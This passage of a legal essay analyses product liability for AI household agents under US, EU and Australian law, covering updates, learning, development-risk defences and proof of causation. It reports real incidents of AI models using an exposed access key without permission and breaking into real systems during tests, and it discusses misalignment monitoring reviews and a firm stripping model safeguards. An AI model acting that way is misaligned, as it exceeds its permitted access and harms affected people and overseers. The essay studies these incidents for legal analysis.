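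Nguyen's version of the risk-utility test could be even harder on them, because it counts only the prevention of accidents similar to the claimant's. If, as assumed earlier, only $12.50 of the $50 comes from routine accidents, a court hearing the grandfather's case would count at most that much. He would do better to propose something narrower, such as a list of devices that the agent must never switch off. If the list cost $1 per user and prevented $2 of accidents like his, leaving it out would be a defect. The hospital patient's family might struggle to find a similarly cheap precaution against skilled criminals.

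The proposal also makes the choice of test depend on how quickly standards develop. Experts can write a standard for calendar software once they have years of experience with it, but the most capable agents will usually be too new to have one. Claimants would then have to prove that a better design was possible in the cases where outsiders know least about the options.

Australia could avoid some of this by asking whether the accident is hard to judge rather than whether the product is complex. *Soule*, a Californian case that Nguyen relies on, similarly lets jurors judge some accidents from everyday experience, even when the product is as complex as a car. Under that approach, the grandfather could still rely on safety expectations, while the hospital patient's family would probably have to show that a better safeguard was worth its cost.

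## Updates, later learning and dangers unknown at sale

A kettle changes only through wear after it leaves the factory, but the maker of an AI agent can replace the agent's model overnight. A court therefore has to decide whether to judge the agent as it was on the day of sale or on some later day, and whose knowledge and expectations to use.

The date as of which a court judges a design can decide a case. Version 3's added safeguard costs $60 per user per year and prevents $50 of harm, so under a risk-utility test the maker can leave it out. Suppose that two years after launch, engineers find a way to provide it for $40. Any copy of Version 3 sold after that without the safeguard is defective. But if courts judge the agents already in people's homes as of the day they were sold, those agents are not defective. The design test then gives the maker no reason to add the safeguard to them, although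 doing so would save a net $10 per user per year, or $10 million a year for a million users.

### The date that each system uses

Under Section 2 of the American Restatement (Third), a product is defective if it has a defect "at the time of sale or distribution". Similarly, section 9(2) of the Australian Consumer Law lists the time when the manufacturer supplied the goods as one of the relevant circumstances, and section 142(a) gives the manufacturer a defence if it proves that the defect did not exist at that time.

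The EU's 1985 directive also set the time of sale as the date for judging a product. If a product stays under the manufacturer's control after sale, Article 7(2)(e) of the 2024 directive instead uses the date it leaves that control. Under the broad definition in Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates, itself or through another company, or if it authorises or consents to somebody else's changes. A household agent that runs on its maker's servers may therefore never leave the maker's control, and a court could judge it by what the public was entitled to expect on the day of the accident.

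Nguyen reads the provision more narrowly, so that the latest update changes the date only for its own features and not for the whole product. Suppose the maker sells an agent in 2027 and adds a payment feature in 2029. On Nguyen's reading, a court would apply 2029 expectations to payments and 2027 expectations to everything else. The wording of Article 7(2)(e) fits the broader reading better, since it refers to the moment when "the product" left the manufacturer's control.

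A maker could try to fix the date by ending support and giving up its power to update the agent, but it could then no longer repair any defect the agent already had. The European Law Institute points out that another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires security updates, so a maker may not be free to end support whenever it likes.

### The maker replaces the model

Suppose a family buys Version 2 of the agent in 2027, and the maker upgrades it to Version 3 over the internet in 2029. A month later, the agent switches off the grandfather's oxygen machine, which Version 2 was unable to do.

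Under Article 11(1)(c) of the new EU Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is normally protected if it shows that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates. Recital 50 gives the example of a smart television whose maker presents it as including a video app, which the buyer has to download from another company. The television's maker is liable for a defect in the app, alongside the app's maker, even though the buyer downloaded it after the sale.

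The upgrade may also be a "substantial modification". Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, it must both alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or raise the level of risk. A manufacturer that foresaw the upgrade can still be liable, because Article 11(2) covers ordinary updates too.

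Whether an upgrade counts as a substantial modification affects how long people have to sue. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. If the maker sold Version 1 in 2027 and upgraded it to Version 3 in 2036, a family would have until 2046 to sue if the upgrade was substantial, but only until 2037 if it was not. Makers therefore have an incentive to describe future upgrades as broadly as they can in their first risk assessment, so that later upgrades are less likely to count as substantial.

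In Australia, the maker could argue under section 142(a) that the defect did not exist when it supplied Version 2. The Treasury recognises this problem and gives the example of a smart fridge that becomes less safe after an update. It says the defence apparently aims to protect manufacturers from defects that arise after they lose control of the goods. A manufacturer loses control of an ordinary fridge when it supplies it, but may keep control of a smart fridge for years afterwards. The Treasury found that the defence may need technical amendments and noted that other parts of the consumer law already use the idea of control.

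Australian law treats software as goods, so until Parliament amends the law, the family's best argument is that the upgrade was a new supply of goods. This is easier to argue for a paid subscription, which resembles hiring the software, than for a free update to a program the family bought outright. If the argument fails, the maker is still liable for defects in what it sold in 2027, but the grandfather has to prove negligence to hold it liable for defects it installed in 2029.

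American courts would also have to decide whether an update is a new sale or distribution. Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) supports the family's case because it covers commercial distribution without a sale, including leases and free products that promote some other business. A free upgrade that keeps subscribers paying seems to fit. The maker could reply that an update is a service on something the family already has, like a mechanic's repair. That reply is more convincing for a small bug fix than for a new model that can do things the old one could not. The Restatement dates from 1998 and does not settle the point.

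Treating every update as a new sale could discourage makers from updating. A maker that fixed one danger would have the whole agent judged by today's standards instead of those at the original sale date. The EU avoids most of this problem by also removing the later-defect defence when a product lacks an update "necessary to maintain safety". According to Recital 51, the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a maker that fails to provide a necessary one may have to pay for the resulting harm.

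That rule has a gap if the customer fails to install the update. Under recital 51, installation is then beyond the manufacturer's control, so the manufacturer can again use the later-defect defence. This may be fair to a family that ignored a reminder, but not to a hospital patient whose ventilator stops because criminals took over that family's agent. The patient would still have a claim if the agent already had the weakness when the manufacturer first sold it.

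### The agent learns from use

Now suppose the maker changes nothing, but the agent learns from the family's silence to switch off more and more devices, including the oxygen machine.

The maker could argue that the defect arose in the family's home. The family could answer that the defect was there from the start, because the maker sold an agent that could learn a dangerous habit. A brake pad that wears out in a month is defective when sold, even though the brakes work perfectly that day. The European Law Institute accepts this kind of argument. It says that if a product became dangerous because its manufacturer designed it to learn, the manufacturer can't use the fact that the defect arose later as a defence.

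An injured person in the United States or Australia could make the same argument, and it matters more there because neither country has a rule based on the manufacturer's control. In most American states, the grandfather would also have to propose a safer way of learning, such as one that cannot override a list of protected devices.

The argument is weaker if the family taught the agent the habit deliberately. If they told it every night to turn off the humming machine in the spare room, and the grandfather later moved into that room with similar equipment, the maker could say that the agent learned what its users wanted. A court would then have to decide whether the agent should have checked what the new machine was.

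Recital 40 of the EU directive adds that continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification, and that the modified product then counts as reaching the market when the modification is "actually made". An agent that adjusts itself slightly every day has no obvious moment when it becomes a new product, whereas an update has a date and a version number. Courts may have to choose a date from the maker's records, if these show when the agent's behaviour changed.

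### Another firm retrains the agent or adds tools

Suppose a second company takes Version 2, retrains it to ask fewer questions, connects it to household devices and sells it under its own name. Under Article 8(2) of the EU directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, is liable as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the harm came from a part it did not change. That is fairly simple to prove if the company replaced a car's brakes and the steering failed. It is much harder for a neural network, because retraining can adjust numbers throughout the model and may leave no separate part unchanged.

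The original maker can argue that the defect arose after the product left its hands, unless it authorised or consented to the changes. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid other companies' additions. An open interface that anyone can use would therefore not amount to consent by itself, but an official store in which the maker approves each tool probably would. A family that adds a tool only for its own use does not become a manufacturer, because Article 8(2) concerns products that somebody supplies or puts into service commercially. But a court may reduce a family member's compensation if that person's own carelessness contributed to the injury.

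Australia has no rule equivalent to the EU's. The Australian Treasury heard that one developer may sell a model to many organisations that each train it on their own data, but it did not think this made AI unique. It compared the supply chain to that of a caravan, whose final maker assembles parts from many companies. A company that retrains a model might already count as a manufacturer because it "processes" goods. Nguyen would prefer an explicit rule like the EU's, limited to substantial modifications so that it does not cover casual users.

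American law on modified products comes largely from machinery cases. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the maker was not responsible for a substantial change that destroyed the machine's safety feature. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a meat grinder injured a teenage worker after his employer removed the guard. The same court held that the maker could still be liable for failing to warn about using the grinder without its guard.

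A developer whose customer strips the safeguards from a model would therefore rely on *Robinson*, and the victim would argue that the developer failed to warn. But a warning would do little good if the customer removed the safeguards on purpose. The victim might do better with another New York rule, which allows a design claim if the manufacturer deliberately built the product so that people could use it without the safety feature. A setting that lets business customers turn off confirmation steps could fall under that rule.

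### Researchers find a dangerous ability

In the last event, the agent does not change. The maker has sold Version 3 since 2027, and in 2029 university researchers discover that it can break into payment networks if someone phrases the request in a particular way. The maker can't claim that the ability arose after the sale, but it can argue that nobody could have known about it. It also has to decide what to do now.

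Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) makes an American seller liable for failing to warn people after a sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. Four conditions must all hold:

- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm
- it can identify the people to warn, and they are probably unaware of the risk
- it can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning
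- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them

A lawnmower maker may not know who owns its older machines, but the maker of an online agent can message every subscriber within minutes. The second half of the third condition, that people can act on the warning, is harder to meet. An honest family cannot stop criminals from using their copies of Version 3, and the criminals might even learn from a detailed warning what to ask for. The maker could warn banks privately, which would help if the banks had time to repair their systems.

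The better response is to fix the agent, but Section 11 of the Restatement makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive requires the recall, or if the seller starts one and carries it out carelessly. That rule makes more sense for cars, which owners have to bring to a garage, than for software, which the maker can repair remotely. Anthropic showed that a maker can add a safeguard to a released model when it brought back its Fable model in July 2026 with a new classifier. A court might also hold that each renewed subscription is a new distribution, in which case a maker that renewed subscriptions after the researchers' discovery would be selling an agent with a danger it knew about.

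Australian law may also require makers to monitor their products after sale. Barry Nilsson's *Not fit for purpose*, a law firm's note on the mesh litigation that ended in a A$300 million settlement, reads the trial judgment as suggesting a duty to evaluate and monitor a product's performance over time. Such a duty would help a negligence claim over an older copy of Version 3 more than a claim under section 9, where the time of supply still matters. In the EU, failing to supply a necessary fix would count against the maker under the rule on missing updates.

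### The development-risk defence

The manufacturer's other argument is the development-risk defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* traces the European debate to thalidomide, a drug that went on sale in Germany in 1957. Doctors prescribed it for nausea in pregnancy, and about 4,000 babies were born with malformations. A 1976 draft of the first product liability directive would have made manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. In 1979 the European Parliament proposed an exemption for such defects. As a compromise, the 1985 directive included the defence but let each country exclude it.

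According to Izquierdo Grau, thalidomide's maker sold the drug without animal or human trials. The danger was therefore unknown at least partly because nobody had looked for it, so thalidomide is not a clear example of an undiscoverable danger. An AI system's abilities could likewise be unknown at least partly because nobody had looked for them.

The European version of the defence is strict. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the Court of Justice held that a manufacturer is judged against the most advanced knowledge in existence, not against what it knew or what was usual in its industry. The knowledge must also have been accessible. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer might have no realistic way of finding. Izquierdo Grau points out that machine translation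 makes such excuses harder to accept. In AI, secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than language. If a company discovers a dangerous ability and keeps the result to itself, the knowledge exists but other makers can't get it.

Article 11(1)(e) of the 2024 directive extends the defence's time frame by referring to knowledge when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Nguyen reads the article as covering that whole period, and recital 52 mentions only the period of control, although the word "or" might seem to let the maker choose the earlier date. On Nguyen's reading, the maker of Version 3 loses the defence once the researchers publish their discovery, at least for later attacks.

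The outcome is less clear if the attack comes in 2028, a year before the discovery. A literal reading of the article could deny the maker the defence, because the knowledge became available while the maker still controlled the agent. A court would more likely consider only the knowledge available at the time of the attack, since a discovery in 2029 could not have helped anyone prevent harm in 2028.

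EU countries can still exclude the defence. Izquierdo Grau reports that, under the old directive, Spain excluded it for medicines and food, and France and Germany for certain blood or pharmaceutical products. Article 18 lets countries keep such rules if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also adopt new ones for specific kinds of product if the rules are proportionate and serve a public interest such as public security or health. The country must send its proposal to the Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion. A government could use this procedure to make developers of highly capable agents liable even for undiscoverable defects. Izquierdo Grau worries that victims of the same AI product would then have different rights in different countries.

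In Australia, the defence in section 142(c) still depends on knowledge at the time the manufacturer supplied the goods. The Federal Court of Australia considered it in *Gill v Ethicon Sàrl & Ors (No 5)* (2019), the trial judgment in the class action over mesh implants. Nguyen explains that the judge called the defence "a very narrow one" and rejected it because the makers had not proved that the knowledge was impossible to acquire earlier. Merck, however, used the defence successfully in the Vioxx case.

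The judge in *Gill* also said that manufacturers must keep up with new knowledge after they start selling a product, and use it in later production. So a discovery in 2029 would affect copies of Version 3 that the maker supplies from then on, but would not remove the defence for copies it supplied in 2027. The Australian Treasury seems to expect more, saying that if people learn that certain code in a language model tends to cause safety defects, a manufacturer that could have found and fixed the problem in time is "highly unlikely" to succeed with the defence. For a model already in use, that is hard to reconcile with section 142(c), unless the knowledge existed at the time of supply or an update counts as a new supply. Nguyen recommends following the EU and extending the period to the whole time the manufacturer keeps control of the product.

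American law mostly handles unknown dangers through the foreseeability requirement in Section 2(b). The injured person has to prove that the danger was foreseeable, whereas in Europe and Australia the maker has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable. New Jersey's supreme court went further in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), holding that asbestos companies could be liable for failing to warn of dangers even if nobody could have known about them. Two years later, in a case about a drug that discoloured children's teeth, the court limited that ruling to its facts.

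### Abilities that nobody tested for

A maker that never tested whether Version 3 could hack could say that it did not know about the ability. In Europe and Australia, that defense fails if anybody could have discovered it. The American standard is easier for makers to meet because, under the Restatement's commentary, courts treat a seller as knowing only what reasonable testing would have revealed. A maker can therefore be excused for skipping a test that was possible but unreasonably expensive.

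The injured person would argue that an ability in a finished model is always discoverable, because the model is a computer file and anyone who had typed the right request in 2027 would have seen the result. The maker would reply that a general-purpose agent can receive an almost unlimited number of requests, and that knowing which one to try is part of the state of knowledge. If a later discovery always proved that an earlier one was possible, the defence would never succeed.

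The strength of the defence depends largely on how the researchers found the ability. The defence should fail if they used a standard hacking test from 2026, but it is much stronger if they used a method that nobody had thought of until 2029. The hard cases are those where the method existed but finding the danger would have taken a great deal of luck or computing power.

Suppose, for example, that Version 3 wrongly switches off a medical device in one home in 100,000 each year. If the maker simulates 10,000 homes for a year, it has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure at all. To have a 95% chance, it would need to simulate about 300,000 homes, and the simulation would have to resemble real homes closely. An American court might decide that this was too much to ask. A European court applying the strict view would probably find the defect discoverable, because the defence concerns knowledge,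 not cost.

Once a million families use the agent, the failure becomes much easier to find. The maker should expect about ten accidents a year, and the chance of at least one in the first six months is over 99%. Under the EU's longer time frame, the maker would soon lose the defence for this kind of failure. But the maker could sell the agent for decades without seeing a disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. Ordinary use reveals little about the most serious dangers, so deliberate testing matters much more for them.

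### Known risks and unforeseen failures

A danger can also be known in general but not in detail. AI agents are known to behave unexpectedly at times, even if nobody predicted that a particular agent would attack a payment network. Izquierdo Grau argues that unpredictability is a known risk of any product that contains AI, so a maker should not be able to treat an unpredictable decision as an undiscoverable defect. Recital 32 of the new directive, on products that can develop unexpected behaviour, supports this view.

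Izquierdo Grau also argues that a self-driving car's decisions are fairly predictable because the car relies on data from its own trips and from other cars. That argument is less convincing for Version 3, which writes new programs for tasks that other agents may never have faced.

Courts have disagreed about similar questions outside AI. In the English case about infected blood, Mr Justice Burton rejected the development risks defence because doctors already knew of the general risk. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar view in a 1995 case about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. But in 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for blood that carried HIV, because the donor's infection was too recent for any test to detect. An Australian court also accepted it for oysters that carried hepatitis A, because the only way to test an oyster was to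 destroy it.

Even Burton's strict approach does not show that general knowledge of a risk is always enough to defeat the defence. Doctors knew that donated blood could carry a particular kind of infection and what it did to patients, whereas "AI can be unpredictable" is a much vaguer warning. Everybody also knows that a new medicine may have unknown side effects. If that knowledge were enough, the defence would be useless for the products that prompted it. Izquierdo Grau quotes two authors who expect the defence to play "a key role" in cases about automated vehicles, especially those with learning algorithms.

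A sensible middle course would be to ask whether the known risk was specific enough for a maker to know what to test. A maker that lets an agent switch off household devices should realise that the agent may switch off the wrong one, so the defence should fail in the grandfather's case. The maker would also struggle to use the defence for the attack on the payment network, because agents had already broken into systems outside their tasks in tests and incidents in 2026.

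The maker would have a better case if Version 3 could forge banks' digital signatures by a mathematical method that no human had considered. More capable systems are more likely to have such abilities, so the defence could become stronger as the possible harm grows. Countries that exclude the defence would place that risk on the maker, while in other countries much of it would fall on the victims of the first attack.

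The table applies to cases where the agent counts as a product, the law covers the kind of harm involved, and the agent is unsafe enough to fail the relevant test.

| Event | United States | European Union (2024 directive) | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's update makes the agent dangerous | Unsettled; strict liability if the update counts as a new distribution | Maker liable | Maker may have a defence unless the update is a new supply |
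| The agent learns a dangerous habit | Maker liable if its way of learning was a design defect at sale | Maker liable | Maker liable if the ability to learn the habit was a defect at supply |
| Another firm retrains the agent or adds tools | That firm may be liable; original maker often not, but it may have to warn | That firm liable if the change is substantial; original maker too if it consented | That firm may count as a manufacturer; original maker probably has a defence |
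| Researchers find a dangerous ability that was there at sale | Maker liable if the risk was foreseeable at sale; it may have to warn users later | Maker liable unless the defect was undiscoverable while it had control | Maker liable unless the defect was undiscoverable at supply |

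## Proving the defect and its link to the harm

In all three systems, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Most of the evidence about an AI agent is on its maker's computers, and much of it makes sense only to engineers. An injured person may therefore lose a valid claim because they cannot prove it.

Take the claim of the grandfather whose oxygen machine Version 3 switched off to save electricity. The family knows little more than that the machine stopped and he suffered brain damage. His lawyers would want:

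- the log of what the agent did that night, including the program it wrote
- a working copy of the model and its instructions as they were at the time
- the results of any tests with household devices
- reports of similar accidents in other homes
- internal discussions of possible safeguards and their cost

### Disclosure in Europe

Under Article 9 of the 2024 directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The grandfather could probably show that his claim is plausible with his hospital records, the oxygen machine's record of when it lost power, and the agent's messages about the electricity bill.

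The European Union limits disclosure to what is "necessary and proportionate". A court might refuse a request for every test the maker ever ran but allow a request for tests involving medical devices. If the maker objects that the documents contain trade secrets, the court can restrict who reads them or who attends the hearing. According to recital 42, a maker may also have to compile or sort its existing evidence into new documents, such as a list of all complaints about medical devices.

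The directive doesn't regulate disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit. If the agent's maker licensed its model from another developer, the grandfather might have to sue that developer too, as the maker of a defective component, to get its test results.

### The European presumptions

Article 10 lets a court presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove. The maker can rebut every presumption in the table.

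| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Use to the grandfather |
|---|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect | Strong if the maker withholds the log |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Doubtful, because few such rules cover household agents |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm | Defect | His best argument |
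| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link | Useful once he has established the defect |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | A good fallback |

The usual example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. The European Law Institute points out that presuming a defect from such a malfunction requires some idea of what the product should never do. An AI agent clearly should never cut off someone's oxygen, but if one did, its maker could reply that the agent had saved electricity, as the family asked.

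The presumption for excessive difficulty suits AI better. Under recital 48, the grandfather would have to argue that proof is too difficult, but he wouldn't have to prove the difficulty or explain how the model works. He would still have to show that a defect was likely. The presumption helps most in countries where courts normally demand a high degree of certainty, and may add little where courts already require only that a claim be more likely than not.

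The grandfather's claim could still fail if the log shows that someone had told the agent the oxygen machine was no longer in use. It could also fail even if everybody agrees on the facts, because the presumptions don't settle how much safety the public is entitled to expect. If the court weighs costs against benefits and finds that no safeguard was worth its cost, the maker may rebut the presumption of a defect. No court has applied Article 10 yet, because it covers only products marketed from 9 December 2026.

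### Discovery and experts in the United States

American claimants can usually get more documents. In federal court, a process called discovery lets each side demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath, if the requests are proportionate to the case. Most state courts have something similar. The grandfather's lawyers could ask for everything on their list and then question the engineer who decided against a safeguard. But if the grandfather agreed to arbitration when he signed up for the agent, he may get much less.

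In most states, the plaintiff must also show a reasonable alternative design, such as a list of devices that the agent must never switch off. In federal court, the judge must find it more likely than not that an expert on the alternative design used enough facts and a reliable method before the jury can hear the testimony. An expert who merely says that the list sounds sensible might not get to testify to the jury, like the expert in the Hardee's coffee case.

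A better expert would add the list to the working copy of the model and repeat the errand 1,000 times. Suppose the agent switches off the oxygen machine in 300 runs without the list and three runs with it. The list would have prevented about 99% of accidents like this one. The expert could also count how often the list blocked harmless actions, which would help the court weigh the harm prevented against the usefulness lost.

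This is much easier than crashing a series of cars, but it is only possible if the maker kept the old version. If the maker deliberately destroyed a model it had a duty to preserve, a federal judge can tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the maker. The consequences are milder if the maker lost the model through carelessness. The claim is most likely to fail here because the plaintiff has no tested alternative design, unless the state lets the plaintiff rely on consumer expectations or an obvious malfunction.

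### The ordinary burden in Australia

In Australia, the grandfather must prove on the balance of probabilities that Version 3 had a safety defect and that the defect injured him. Australia has no equivalent of Article 10, although judges can draw inferences from the circumstances. In the Federal Court, parties have to disclose documents through discovery only if a judge orders it.

He does not need to show an alternative design, so he could do without the documents about safeguards. The log matters more, because the maker may blame a power cut or a fault in the oxygen machine, and his claim could fail if he cannot rule those out. He might also never sue, since losing parties in Australia usually pay much of the winner's legal costs, and a family may not want to take that risk.

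The Australian Treasury accepted that AI's opacity can make claims hard to prove, and that people without expertise may not understand the evidence even if they obtain it. A customer who wants a refund need only show that the product malfunctioned, not why. Someone who sues for damages must also show that the malfunction caused the harm, and the Treasury thought this heavier burden was appropriate because more money is at stake. It found "insufficient evidence" that Australia needed a presumption of causation, but its review did not include a detailed study of burdens of proof.

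The Treasury considered the AI Liability Directive, a separate European proposal for claims based on fault. The European Commission had announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw that proposal. The Treasury objected mainly that claimants should have to prove causation. This objection is weaker against Article 10's presumption for typical harm, because the claimant must first establish a defect and the maker can still show that something else caused the injury.

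### Safeguards that prevent only some accidents

Statistics about a safeguard may not be enough to prove causation. Version 2's added safeguard prevents $10 of the $20 in expected harm. If that means it prevents half of the accidents, a victim with no other evidence can show only a 50% chance that it would have prevented the injury, and proof that something is more likely than not requires a chance above 50%.

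For Version 3, the chance is only 25%. If the safeguard cost $40 instead of $60, leaving it out would be a defect, but every victim with only this statistic would still lose, and the maker would pay nothing for the defect. Victims therefore need evidence about their own accidents. The family whose pipe burst can testify that they would have answered "no" if Version 2 had asked about cancelling the heating, and the grandfather can use the expert's experiment.

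Proof of causation also depends on which defect the claimant alleges. If the grandfather alleges a missing safeguard, he has to show that the safeguard would have worked. In Europe or Australia, he could argue instead that the product is defective because the agent cuts off oxygen machines, and then he only has to show that it cut off his.

Even an expert with full access may be unable to explain why an AI system failed. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) studies hypothetical accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. It argues that proof would be difficult even if the maker handed over its documents, training data and logs, partly because these systems learn statistical patterns instead of causes. A vision system, for example, may recognise an object in one light and miss it in another. Repeating the errand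 avoids some of this problem because it can show that a safeguard works without anyone having to explain the model. It is less useful if the accident involved other companies' agents and nobody can recreate what they did.

### What developers publish about their own systems

AI developers publish a lot about what their systems do wrong. A system card, for example, describes how a developer tested a new model and what the developer found. Claimants can use such documents to show that a danger was foreseeable or a safeguard was feasible. Claimants can also read these documents before suing, and in Europe this could help them make a claim plausible enough to obtain disclosure.

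By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, the latest of which Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In an earlier case, a model looking for a California county's earnings figures found an exposed access key and used it without permission. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered this on 25 May. A claimant could argue that from then on OpenAI should have foreseen similar conduct, and that other makers should have foreseen it from September, when OpenAI published the case. OpenAI wrote that these examples may reveal problems that other developers will encounter "as their systems reach similar capabilities".

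The cases are weak evidence of how likely an accident is. OpenAI warned that they don't reflect how often its models misbehave, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. A maker could object that an agent's misuse of an access key gave no warning that another agent would switch off an oxygen machine. The access-key case could be more useful to the hospital patient's family, because it also involved unauthorised access.

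Risk reports cover dangers more systematically. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses safeguards such as classifiers that block dangerous actions, which a claimant could use as evidence of what is feasible. It also has a section on the limitations of its assessment of misaligned models, which a claimant could use as evidence of what the company knew. In American federal courts, a company's own statements are generally admissible against it. An outside review may be inadmissible hearsay if a claimant offers it to prove that its criticisms are true, but it can be used to show that the company knew about them.

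Both sides could quote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They described their review as fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

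Public documents can leave out the evidence a claimant most needs. Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Examples missing from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A court could order a developer to disclose such material if it was relevant to an accident.

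Developers can also search very large numbers of records. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using its own model to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no other cases as serious. After these searches, a developer would struggle to argue that it could not search its test records for one kind of accident. The missed case shows, however, that a first search may not be enough, and searching customers' conversations would raise harder privacy questions.

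### Whether liability discourages testing

If test results can become evidence in court, a developer may prefer not to run the test or publish the results. This is a serious problem because outsiders depend on developers to find many of the dangers.

The strength of this incentive depends on the liability rule. Suppose a test costs $2 per user and would reveal a danger that does $10 of harm and costs $3 to fix. If a maker must pay for the harm even when it didn't know of the danger, it will run the test, because testing and fixing cost only $5 in total. It will skip the test and pay nothing if it is liable only for dangers it knew about. American law reduces the advantage of not testing by treating a seller as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed, but a claimant may struggle to prove what a test nobody ran would have shown.

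The European disclosure rules discourage makers from withholding evidence, since a maker that does so faces a presumption of defect. They do less to discourage makers from skipping tests, because a test that was never run has no results to withhold. Other parts of the directive give makers some reason to test. The maker has to prove the development-risk defence, which is harder without good tests, and a lack of test results may support a claimant's argument that proof is excessively difficult.

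Laws other than liability law, such as the EU's AI Act or the rules for companies that sell shares, can also impose duties to test and disclose. In its October 2026 filing with the American securities regulator, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. By contrast, an analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* said that OpenAI's disclosure process "remains internal and voluntary". OpenAI has kept publishing incidents while facing many lawsuits, so liability has not stopped disclosure altogether, though nobody outside the company knows what it has chosen not to publish.

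### A user who acts on the output

Suppose Version 3 only recommends switching off an "idle" device, and the grandfather's tired daughter taps "approve". The maker would say that she caused the injury. Under Article 13 of the EU directive, a third party's conduct does not reduce the maker's liability if a defect also caused the harm. The court can reduce compensation only for the fault of the injured person or of someone that person is responsible for.

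Article 13 leaves open whether the defect caused the harm when a person made the final decision. The European Law Institute explains that the answer depends on national law, which varies by country. Its example is a person who dies by suicide after a chatbot suggests it, when bullying may also have contributed. The institute cites a 2020 study by Christiane Wendehorst and Yannic Duller, who proposed treating people's foreseeable reactions, including their tendency to trust automated advice, as part of how software operates. On that view, the daughter's tap would not break the link between the defect and the injury.

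American courts also ask whether the reaction was foreseeable. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's supreme court held the station liable in negligence because reckless driving was a foreseeable result of the contest. Causation is harder to prove in suicide cases. With some exceptions, courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke the causal link. A chatbot maker's records of users in crisis could help a family argue that the death was foreseeable.

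### A criminal who misuses the system

A third party's crime does not always break the causal link either. In *Price v. Blaine Kern Artista* (1995), somebody pushed an entertainer wearing an oversized mask of President George Bush, and the mask's weight injured his neck as he fell. He argued that the mask should have had a harness. Nevada's supreme court let his claim against the maker continue because a jury could find that such a push was foreseeable.

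The hospital patient's family could similarly argue that criminals foreseeably try to trick agents. In Europe, Article 13 applies to criminals too. But the presumption for obvious malfunctions may not help the family, because the European Union describes foreseeable use in recital 46 partly in terms of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

The maker could also argue that the criminals would have succeeded without its agent. Suppose an attack on a hospital succeeds 60 times in 100 with Version 3 and 40 times in 100 with a rival's agent. If Version 3 had refused and the criminals had used the rival's agent instead, 40 of the 60 successful attacks would probably have happened anyway. The chance that a refusal would have saved this patient is therefore only about 33%. If the rival's agent succeeded six times in 100, the chance would be 90%.

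### A firm that removes the safeguards

Suppose another company removes Version 3's safeguards and sells the result, and criminals use it against the hospital. An expert could give the criminals' request to the original version. If the original refuses, the modified version probably complied because its safeguards had been removed. If the original also complies, the second company can argue that the removal changed nothing.

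When two companies are liable for the same harm, the EU directive lets the victim claim the full amount from either, and the companies can then divide the loss between themselves. To claim from the original maker, the victim would have to show that it is liable too, for example because the maker's safeguards were defectively easy to remove. If the original maker supplied only the model, it can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished agent.

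### Whether capability makes causation easier to prove

Greater capability generally makes other people's conduct more foreseeable. Users are more likely to follow the advice of a system that is usually right, and criminals have more reason to misuse a system that can break into a hospital's computers. Developers also test advanced models for dangerous skills, and their published results make it harder to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable.

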